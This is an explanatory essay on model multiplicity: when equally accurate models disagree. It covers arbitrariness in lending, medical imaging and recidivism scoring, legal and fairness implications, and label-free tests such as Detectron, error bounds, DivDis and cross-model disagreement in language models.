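Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which somebody deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which people make without thinking or without knowing they had a choice. The city can defend its lottery by pointing out that the families' claims were equal. A bank that never looked for a second model has no such defence. This is a good reply, but it weakens the original complaint, because the bank could resolve it by finding several good models, drawing one at random and recording why. The applicant's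 chance of a loan might not change.

Premise 4 is easier to defend outside private business. Black and colleagues note that governments have a special legal duty to decide consistently. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) argues that patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment, and that they cannot meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally good models.

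### When every lender uses the same model

Even if a single arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody, the same refusal everywhere can do serious harm. Suppose an applicant tries ten lenders, and 40% of the equally good models would accept the application. If each lender independently picks one of these models at random, the probability that all ten refuse is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If they all use the same randomly picked model, it is 60%. The applicant gets four offers on average either way, but with a shared model the applicant gets either ten or none.

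| Share of good models that accept the applicant | Refused by all ten: separate models | Refused by all ten: one shared model | Refused by all ten: majority vote of all good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 60% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 80% | 100% |

Disagreement between lenders' models protects applicants, because one lender may approve someone another has rejected. The protection is weaker if lenders buy their models from the same vendor or train separate models on the same data, since they may then reject the same people.

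Being shut out of all borrowing would also hurt someone whom the lenders refused for a good reason, but the lenders could weigh that reason against the harm. If their rule is arbitrary, they have no such reason. This objection is stronger than the original because it requires companies to justify their choices only when the combined effect is to exclude someone from something important.

### Diagnoses that depend on the seed

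To see how often a patient's diagnosis depends on chance, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. They trained 50 copies of each network design on each kind of image, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. In their main experiments, the share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

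Premise 1 is harder to establish than these figures suggest. The team's main statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the most accurate copy of the same design. But there were only 156 ultrasound test images, and for one design the test would not have distinguished a copy that misread 7% of them from one that misread 17%. A more sensitive test, which compares two copies image by image, distinguished the best copy of one design for abdominal scans from 88% of the others. Some of that copy's lead was probably luck, since the team picked it for its score on the same images. Still, two models may differ in accuracy even when a test fails to show it, and a patient assessed by the worse one can simply object that it is less accurate.

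More accurate models disagreed less. Black and colleagues had expected more complex models to disagree more, because they are more sensitive to chance events in training. In the medical study, however, a larger network raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about ten percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

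The team also tested groups of two, five and ten copies that gave a diagnosis only when every member agreed. On the cases they answered, these groups were usually more accurate and consistent than single models, except for two of the four designs on breast ultrasounds. They also left more cases for doctors. On chest X-rays, the groups still agreed on some wrong diagnoses, and a doctor who saw only the disputed cases would have missed them.

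### A prison risk score

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff judge whether someone will reoffend. Its scores inform parole decisions. They turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then trained simple scoring models in two stages, first optimizing for accuracy and then searching among nearly as accurate models for those with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

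The search produced 78 models, which the researchers tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. This is much more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. Suppose each model were wrong about a third of people, roughly the error rate of the first-stage models, and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible. Then 26 models would be wrong and 52 right about each person, so 26 × 52 = 1,352 of the 3,003 pairs would disagree, and average agreement would be only 55%. The models instead tended to make the same mistakes, even though they weighted the facts about a person quite differently. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

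Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and point out that prisoners rarely have the information to contest a score themselves. The results for the 2019 releases were:

| | Average first-stage model | Lowest score from the 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
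| Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders predicted not to reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

In this group, the policy would wrongly label about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend, and miss about 80 more who did. Balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, barely changed. The policy therefore mostly exchanges one kind of mistake for another, which raises ordinary accuracy because 71% of the people did not reoffend. Its balanced accuracy was still higher than that of combining the models' predictions or picking a model at random for each person.

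The policy also needs a firm rule about which models to include. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so with enough models the policy could rate almost everyone as low-risk. Someone has to decide how lenient the policy should be, because the models' disagreement cannot determine that.

### What people consider fair

Survey evidence only partly supports the argument from arbitrariness. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 US adults. Each person read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or upgrading airline passengers. They rated the system's fairness, learned that a second model matched human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and rated the system again.

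Average ratings did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, confidence in the fairness and quality of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points, and approval of using the system at all rose by 0.13. The researchers suggest that other worries about AI may matter more to people, or that some participants did not fully understand the problem. No participant learned that the models disagreed about his or her own case, which is the situation the argument is about.

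People had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagree. When repeatedly asked to choose between two randomly selected remedies, they chose a human expert 79.5% of the time it was offered, and a random decision only 27.9% of the time it was offered. They preferred an expert more strongly when the stakes were high. Training a more complex model was also fairly popular, but keeping the original model was not.

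Even so, people usually preferred keeping the original model to deciding at random. Meyer and colleagues observe that someone who encounters the system only once has no mathematical reason for this preference, because the result is equally unpredictable either way. People may value a fixed rule because they can hold somebody accountable for it. The survey shows which procedures Americans are likely to accept, but their dislike of lotteries does not prove that lotteries are unfair.

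### Choosing the model that treats groups more equally

Being able to choose between equally accurate models can also reduce harm. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and all of them would repay. One model refuses 30 of the women and 10 of the men, and another refuses 20 of each. The models are equally accurate because each makes 40 mistakes, but a lender that also wants to treat men and women equally has a reason to choose the second.

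This makes premise 3 false. At least ten men whom the first model would have accepted are now denied loans, but the lender can tell them why it chose the other model. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's point that nobody was entitled to the first model, so these men have not lost anything they had a right to.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) finds that picking at random from equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than searching for the fairest. Its theory covers every possible set of yes-or-no decisions about a given group of people, including some that no ordinary training procedure could produce, so a real lender may gain less from the search.

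In the Catalan study, the gain shrank on new data. The study compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrong "will reoffend" predictions. In training, the gap between them was 30 points for the average first-stage model and 14 points for the lowest-score policy applied to the fairer models. Among people released in 2019, the gap was already down to 2.5 points for the first-stage models, and the policy reduced it to 0.5.

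US discrimination law can give companies a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Dai and colleagues describe how a disparate-impact case works as of 2025. The challenger first shows that a company's system gives loans, housing or jobs to different groups at different rates. The company then replies that its business needs the system, often arguing that no other model is as accurate. The challenger can still win by producing an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity. Since such alternatives often exist, some legal scholars argue that companies should have to look for them before anyone sues.

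The search has to target outcomes directly, because removing gender from a model may change none of its decisions. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that gave identical answers, although explanations attributed one model's answers to gender and the other's to income and tax payments.

### A proposal under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using disagreement between models to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. Articles 11 and 13 require the provider, the company that develops a system, to describe its performance to the authorities and to deployers, the organisations that use it. Where appropriate, this includes performance for specific persons. For each person, Frohnapfel and colleagues would calculate:

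conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of equally good models that output yes, and n₀ the number that output no. If 70 models select an applicant for an interview and 30 do not, the ratio is 0.3. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Providers would give deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for anyone the system assesses, and deployers would send people with high ratios to a human decision-maker. The team acknowledges that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers.

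The calculation can take fairly little computing. For small decision trees trained on the COMPAS criminal records, 500 retrained models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for an exact list of more than two million trees. But retraining has to vary the data as well as the seed. In an artificial dataset where the outcome was a true coin toss in half the cases, training 10,000 models on the same sample left much of the conflict undetected, while training 200 models on resampled data revealed most of it. The medical study changed only the seed, so it probably understates how many diagnoses depend on chance.

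The proposal has three weaknesses. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. Like other measures of disagreement, the conflict ratio misses mistakes that all the models share. A high ratio can also mislead if the tolerance is wide. In one of the team's experiments, the best model was 77.6% accurate, and models up to ten percentage points worse still counted as comparable. A rejected applicant has little to complain about if only much less accurate models would have accepted them.

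None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Technical standards for measuring accuracy were still being prepared when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, so regulators may still choose a different measure.

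### Which remedy removes which harm

The remedies address different complaints, and some of them conflict:

| Remedy | Harm it removes or reduces | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of many models | The result depends on one training run | Shared mistakes, and exclusion everywhere if all institutions use the same vote |
| Abstain and ask a person | A model settles a disputed case | Mistakes on which all models agree, and inconsistent human decisions |
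| Draw a model at random for each decision | One rule excludes the same person every time | Similar people get different answers |
| Each institution draws its own model | Every institution refuses the same person | Each result still depends on chance |
| Choose by a second criterion | Avoidable gaps between groups, and the lack of a reason for the choice | Conflicts between models that meet the criterion |
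| Give the most favourable answer | The person judged bears the cost of the models' doubt | More wrong decisions in people's favour |

Black and colleagues recommend that developers first write down everything an acceptable model must do, with reasons, and keep only the models that comply. For a lender, the requirements could be at least 95% accuracy, reliance only on recent banking activity, and nearly equal approval rates for people in each group who would repay. If the remaining models still disagree, the best remedy depends on who is deciding. A majority vote among the models suits a government office, which has to be consistent and is often the only one of its kind. In hiring and lending, where people can apply elsewhere, it is better for each company to pick its own model at random. For advertisements, picking a model at random each time is harmless and may serve users better. If 70%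 of the models predict that someone prefers credit card adverts and 30% predict car adverts, the person sees some of each.

Abstaining works only if somebody then decides the disputed cases. If the bank leaves those applications unapproved, it has in effect refused them. Giving each person the most favourable answer from any model fails when there isn't enough to go around. An airline with three empty first-class seats, for example, cannot upgrade every passenger whom at least one model would select.

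These cases form a third category, alongside misgeneralization and harmless indifference. Engineers can correct misgeneralization by replacing a model that follows the wrong rule, but replacing one of the bank's models with the other only changes which applicants lose. The choice between the models would be harmless if only the bank's preferences counted, but it also affects the applicants.

When no model is worse, arbitrary decisions wrong people in fewer cases than the original argument implies. They clearly do so when made by institutions that owe people consistency, such as courts and hospitals, or when arbitrary rules exclude the same people nearly everywhere. A single refusal by one of many lenders is unlucky for the applicant but harder to count as a wrong. If outcomes later show that one model systematically misjudges a recognisable group, the group's complaint is about error rather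 than arbitrariness. A public agency that regards fair treatment as part of its job is not indifferent between the models, so it should state that requirement before choosing one.

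## Tests for use when the right answers are unknown

A stated requirement helps only if somebody can check whether a model meets it, and many stress tests can't check this without correct answers. A hospital with a new scanner may have fifty images from it and no diagnoses yet. It can still run models on those images and look for disagreement. What it can learn depends on how it trained the models and what it is willing to assume.

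### Training models to disagree

Copies that differ only in their random seed may share a weakness, so their agreement about the new pictures is weak evidence. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, present a test called Detectron that looks for disagreement on purpose:

1. Take the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data P and a small batch Q of new cases without labels.
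2. Train another classifier g, of the same type and by the same method, to keep giving the right answers on P but to contradict f on Q.
3. Set aside the cases in Q on which g contradicts f, and train another classifier to contradict f on the rest. Train up to five classifiers this way.
4. Calculate φ, the share of the batch on which at least one of them contradicts f.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times on batches of the same size, drawn from familiar data that f never trained on.
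6. Raise an alarm if φ for the new batch is higher than in 95 of those hundred runs.

A classifier that fits the training data can contradict f on few familiar cases, but it can easily contradict f on new cases if the training data hardly constrain the answers there. The comparison in step 6 is essential because a large network can memorise individual cases and will eventually contradict f on every case, familiar or new. The team therefore stops training early, for instance when g's accuracy on held-out familiar data has fallen by more than five points.

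Each new classifier minimises this loss:

L = (1/|P ∪ Q|) · [ Σ over P of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ over Q of ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) ]

The ordinary loss ℓ is small when g gives a high probability to the correct answer y. The disagreement loss ℓ̃ is small when g gives little probability to f's answer and spreads the rest evenly:

ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) = −(1/(N − 1)) · Σ over c ≠ f(x) of log g_c(x)

Here N is the number of possible answers and g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to answer c. With two possible answers, this amounts to training g on the opposite of what f predicts.

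The weight λ is set to 1/(|Q| + 1) so that fitting the training data takes priority over contradicting f. Suppose g earns one point for each right answer on P and λ points for each contradiction on Q. With 50 new cases, λ is 1/51, so contradicting f on all 50 earns 50/51 of a point, which is less than g would lose by getting one more training case wrong. An earlier, theoretical method gave the training data the same priority by copying the whole set once for each example in it, which would turn 10,000 examples into 100 million. The point count is only a guide, because real training minimises a smooth loss and doesn't add up points, so the team also monitors g's accuracy.

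Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on three changes that had lowered the deployed model's performance. The table compares the test with counting disagreements among ordinary copies trained with different seeds. All the figures are for a false alarm rate of 5% on unchanged batches.

| New data | Deployed model's performance | Detected from 10 cases: ordinary copies | Detected from 10 cases: Detectron | Detected from 50 cases: ordinary copies | Detected from 50 cases: Detectron |
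|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object | 87% → 77% accuracy | 23% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 93% → 81% accuracy | 10% | 97% | 13% | 96% |
| Heart patients from other clinics | 0.88 → 0.70 AUC | 2% | 24% | 32% | 82% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The heart comparison is slightly uneven because Detectron used decision trees and the ordinary copies were neural networks. The tissue slides are the clearest case for deliberately searching for disagreement, because ordinary copies mostly agreed about the new hospital's slides even though accuracy had fallen by 12 points.

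A variant of Detectron averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers and tests whether the averages are less certain on the new batch. It detected the change in heart patients 45% of the time with 10 cases and every time with 50. In both versions, the hundred comparison runs can be done before deployment, but testing each new batch requires further training. A clinic that tests one batch a week can expect two or three false alarms a year.

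### What "harmful" means in this test

In the Detectron paper, Ginsberg and colleagues call a change in the inputs harmful if at least two models of the same type do well on the old data but are more likely to disagree with each other on the new data. This definition doesn't require harm to people, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. An alarm from Detectron means that nobody can assume f is still accurate. But f may still be accurate, and any mistakes it makes may not matter to anyone.

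Some changes in the inputs don't reduce a model's accuracy. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees read digits at −5 and 85 degrees just as well. A test for any change in the inputs would flag the new angles, but Detectron should not flag them if every good network of that type classifies the digits the same way.

Whether models disagree also depends on their type. In an artificial example, the correct boundary between two classes was a simple curve. Straight-line classifiers that fitted the training data always agreed on two new groups of points, even the distant one. Curves of the right complexity disagreed only about the distant group, and more flexible curves disagreed about both. An overseer who tests models that are too simple may therefore get no warning.

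The test also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If doctors redefine a disease, the model's answers may become wrong even though the pictures look exactly as before, and no test on unlabelled pictures can detect that.

An alarm can lead to harm. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, Detectron quickly flagged photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that if a hospital responds to such an alarm only by withdrawing the model, the affected patients may get worse care, and they recommend collecting more varied data.

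### A correction to the loss

With more than two possible answers, a classifier can minimise the disagreement loss and still agree with f where it should disagree. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, trace this to the way the loss rewards spreading probability evenly.

Suppose there are five possible answers, and one kind of case occurs in both the old and the new data. For this kind of case, contradicting f counts twice as much as agreeing with it, so g should contradict f. But the total loss is smallest when g gives f's answer a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four answers 1/6, so g's most probable answer is still the same as f's.

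The corrected loss depends only on the probability of f's answer:

ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) = −log(1 − g_f(x)(x))

In the example, g still assigns probability 1/3 to f's answer, but it can now put the remaining 2/3 on one other answer without penalty, and that answer becomes g's prediction. With two possible answers, the old and new losses are identical.

Marchant and colleagues repeated the heart-disease test with five levels of severity instead of a yes or no. The chance that a changed batch scored higher than an unchanged one rose from 82% to 91% with 10 patients per batch, and from 91% to 98% with 20. With 50, the old loss was already almost perfect.

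### From disagreement to a limit on error

An alarm doesn't tell the hospital how inaccurate its model may have become. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper limit. A model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the truth, so the following always holds:

error on new data = error on old data + [disagreement with the truth on new data − disagreement with the truth on old data]

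Without labels, nobody can calculate the bracket. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the truth with a critic, a simple classifier built on the network's own internal features or outputs. They train it to agree with the model on old data and contradict it on new data, which makes the bracket as large as possible. If the critic's bracket is at least as large as the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

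error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ + √((n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new))

Δ is the measured value of the bracketed term for the critic, n_old and n_new are the numbers of cases, and the square-root term allows for unlucky samples. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of old cases, and the critic contradicts it on 3% of old cases and 25% of new ones, so Δ is 22 points. With 5,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.01, the limit is 8 + 22 + 4.8, or about 35%. With only 68 new cases, the square-root term grows from 4.8 to 19 points.

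The limit depends almost entirely on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that some assumption is unavoidable, and that theirs is equivalent to the limit itself apart from the allowance for sampling. They defend it by arguing that nobody chose the true rule to make the model fail, so a critic trained to do that should usually make the model look worse than the true rule does. In their experiments on 11 image collections, the limit held in 99% of cases for most training methods when the critic used the network's outputs, though it was off by 15 points on average. Four rival methods estimated the error more closely, within 7 to 11 points on average, but underestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases.

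The assumption is less safe for networks trained to make old and new data look alike internally, because this training also removes the differences a critic needs. The limit held in only 75% of cases for those networks. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments, the limits also failed more often than guaranteed at small values of δ, with either loss. Using their corrected loss revealed more disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons, which raises the limit and makes it safer.

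### Building models that differ on purpose

A hospital that has reason to doubt its model still needs a better one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes training several models that fit the training data in different ways, then using a few labels to choose among them. In the paper's example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both classify all the training pictures correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows which model learned the intended rule.

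Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. The total loss is:

Σ_i (error of head i on old data) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} I(head i, head j) + λ₂ · Σ_i D(head i's mix of answers ‖ expected mix)

I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on new, unlabelled cases. It measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to every new case.

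Rewarding disagreement alone would not work. Suppose half the new cows and half the new camels stand on grass and the rest on sand. A head that reverses every answer of the animal classifier disagrees with it on all the pictures, yet it uses the same feature, and the mutual information between their answers is one bit, the maximum. The background classifier disagrees with the animal classifier on only half the pictures, but knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, so the mutual information is zero.

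People choose a head by labelling the new cases on which the heads differ most. With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right on each disputed case. If the better head is right on 80% of those cases, the chance of identifying it is 80% with one label and 94% with five. Labelling cases at random is less efficient. If the heads disagree on a tenth of the new cases, 16 random labels have a 19% chance of including no disputed case.

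Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82%, compared with 35% for an ordinary pair of models. Using labels to choose between two ordinary models raised accuracy only to 36%, because neither had learned to recognise the birds. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, it was 90% accurate, and the best of five rival methods reached 87%. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, where it scored 55% on the hardest group, compared with 81% for a method tuned with extra labels for the groups.

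Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, make models differ in what they respond to. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For every pair of models and every training picture, they penalise the overlap between the two gradients:

overlap = cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

The overlap is zero if one model responds only to the animal and the other only to the background, but also if the two models respond to neighbouring pixels of the same animal. The second kind of difference is not useful, so a further penalty discourages models from responding to changes that would not occur in natural pictures, such as a change in one isolated pixel.

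Teney and colleagues built test pictures from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to predict the label. A standard network learned only the digits and did no better than guessing when another tile determined the answer. The researchers also trained eight models with both penalties and then fine-tuned them. The best models for the four tiles had accuracies of 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, compared with 99.9%, 92.4%, 80.8% and 68.6% for training directly on each tile. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the full method raised accuracy from 68% to 82.5%. All these results assume that somebody picks the best model for each test.

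### Why ordinary test scores cannot make the choice

Suppose two zoos have the same collection of photographs, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One zoo wants to sort the pictures by animal and the other by background. Their labels are identical, so any given model gets the same training and held-out scores for both zoos. A procedure that chooses a model from those scores must choose the same one for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Unlabelled pictures of cows on sand don't help it choose correctly, because both zoos could have the same ones.

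Adding an assumption can break the tie, but the assumption may be false. For example, a preference for the simplest rule would always choose the digit in the pictures with four tiles, even for a user who cares about the vehicles. With real data, one model usually scores higher than the other, but Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals was unrelated to accuracy on slides from new ones. Accuracy on a labelled sample of 1% of the new hospital's slides, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the rest.

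People can sometimes choose between models without labelling new data. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer for a training picture, but heat maps showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from that one picture, using knowledge of the task that the scores did not contain.

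### Disagreement as a sign of error in language models

A language model can be wrong and certain, in which case its own confidence gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how much the answer surprises another model. The checking model reads the question and the answer, and writes nothing itself. Its surprise is:

surprise = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log p(word t | question and earlier words) )

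T is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the answer. If the checking model gives each one a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. In one example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and a Qwen model gave 1942 a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana report how often each measure is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, the checking model's surprise at the answer averaged 0.73, and the answering model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. The checking model did not have to be more capable than the answering model. Results on trivia questions were mixed. When a Qwen model checked a Llama model of similar size with a reference text available, Qwen's surprise reached 0.77, while Llama's surprise at its own answer reached 0.89. All seven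 models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

### When models make the same mistake

If the checking model shares the mistake, it won't be surprised. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

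false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, five times as high. It could be as high as 5% if the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

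The team tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They also trained probes, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers and 9.1% with one type of probe. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated. A second model's probe rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the better probe accepted.

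Using models from different developers did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower between families, but false agreement was slightly higher. About half of false agreement comes from the term p₁p₂, which depends only on the models' accuracy.

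### A minimum that needs no labels

Overseers can prove that some shared errors exist by asking about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs:

| Verdicts | Pairs | What the overseer can tell without labels |
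|---|---|---|
| Both models accept both claims | 6 | They share an error |
| Both accept only the false claim | 4 | They agree, and may be right or wrong |
| Both accept only the true claim | 66 | They agree, and may be right or wrong |
| There is no claim that both accept | 24 | There is no false agreement |

False agreement is 10%, but the overseer can prove only that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues show that no method can raise this minimum without further assumptions. If somebody swapped which claim was true in one of the 66 pairs that both models got right, their agreement would become a shared error, but every verdict would stay the same. For the same reason, the overseer can be certain only that false agreement is at most 76%, the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim.

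In real tests, the models' written answers leaned towards yes, which made contradictions common. After the team corrected for this, the minimum proved by contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the claims. On three of the sets of claims, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the proven minimum was 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements, the risk of false agreement was below 3%. A model trained to answer pairs of conflicting claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so its minimum will be close to zero however often it is wrong.

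To look for the remaining errors, an overseer can rank the claims that both probes accepted by the less confident probe's confidence, and review those with the lowest confidence first. With one type of probe, 23% of the claims in the first tenth of this ranking were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. The ranking requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

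### Where indifference enters

These tests differ in what they need and in whether the principal's wishes play any part:

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | Can it tell harm from indifference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | Labelled old data, a batch of new cases and further training | New cases on which good models of the same type can easily disagree | No, unless somebody first merges interchangeable answers |
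| Rosenfeld and Garg's limit | The same, plus the assumption about the critic | The highest error rate compatible with the assumption | No, it counts every departure from the correct label |
| Deliberately different models | Unlabelled cases, plus a few labels or a person's judgment | Which learned rule is the intended one | Yes, if the principal supplies the answers and can say that either will do |
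| Another model's surprise | A second language model | Answers that the second model considers improbable | No |
| Pairs of opposite claims | Two models, and pairs with exactly one true claim | A minimum rate of shared error | No, it assumes that one answer is right |

Suppose a firm's program sorts mail into complaints, adverts and newsletters, and nobody minds if it confuses the last two. When a new supplier starts writing to the firm, Detectron may raise an alarm merely because good classifiers can disagree about which messages are adverts and which are newsletters. If the firm merges those two labels before the test, only disagreements about which messages are complaints count, but someone has to decide beforehand that the difference between adverts and newsletters is harmless.

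The surprise score has no such adjustment. Like a count of disagreements, it can be the same whether an answer contains a harmless synonym or a dangerous dose.

Testing a model with pairs of opposite claims can make indifference look like an error. If an overseer asks whether "begin" is acceptable in a sentence, and then whether "start" is, a model can correctly say yes to both. The proof of a shared error works only when exactly one claim is true, so it doesn't apply to choices on which the principal has no preference.

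Comparing deliberately different models comes closest to separating harmful underspecification from harmless indifference, because it produces specific cases for the principal to judge. But the principal must be able to answer "either will do", because five forced choices between two models always produce a winner, even if the principal is indifferent.
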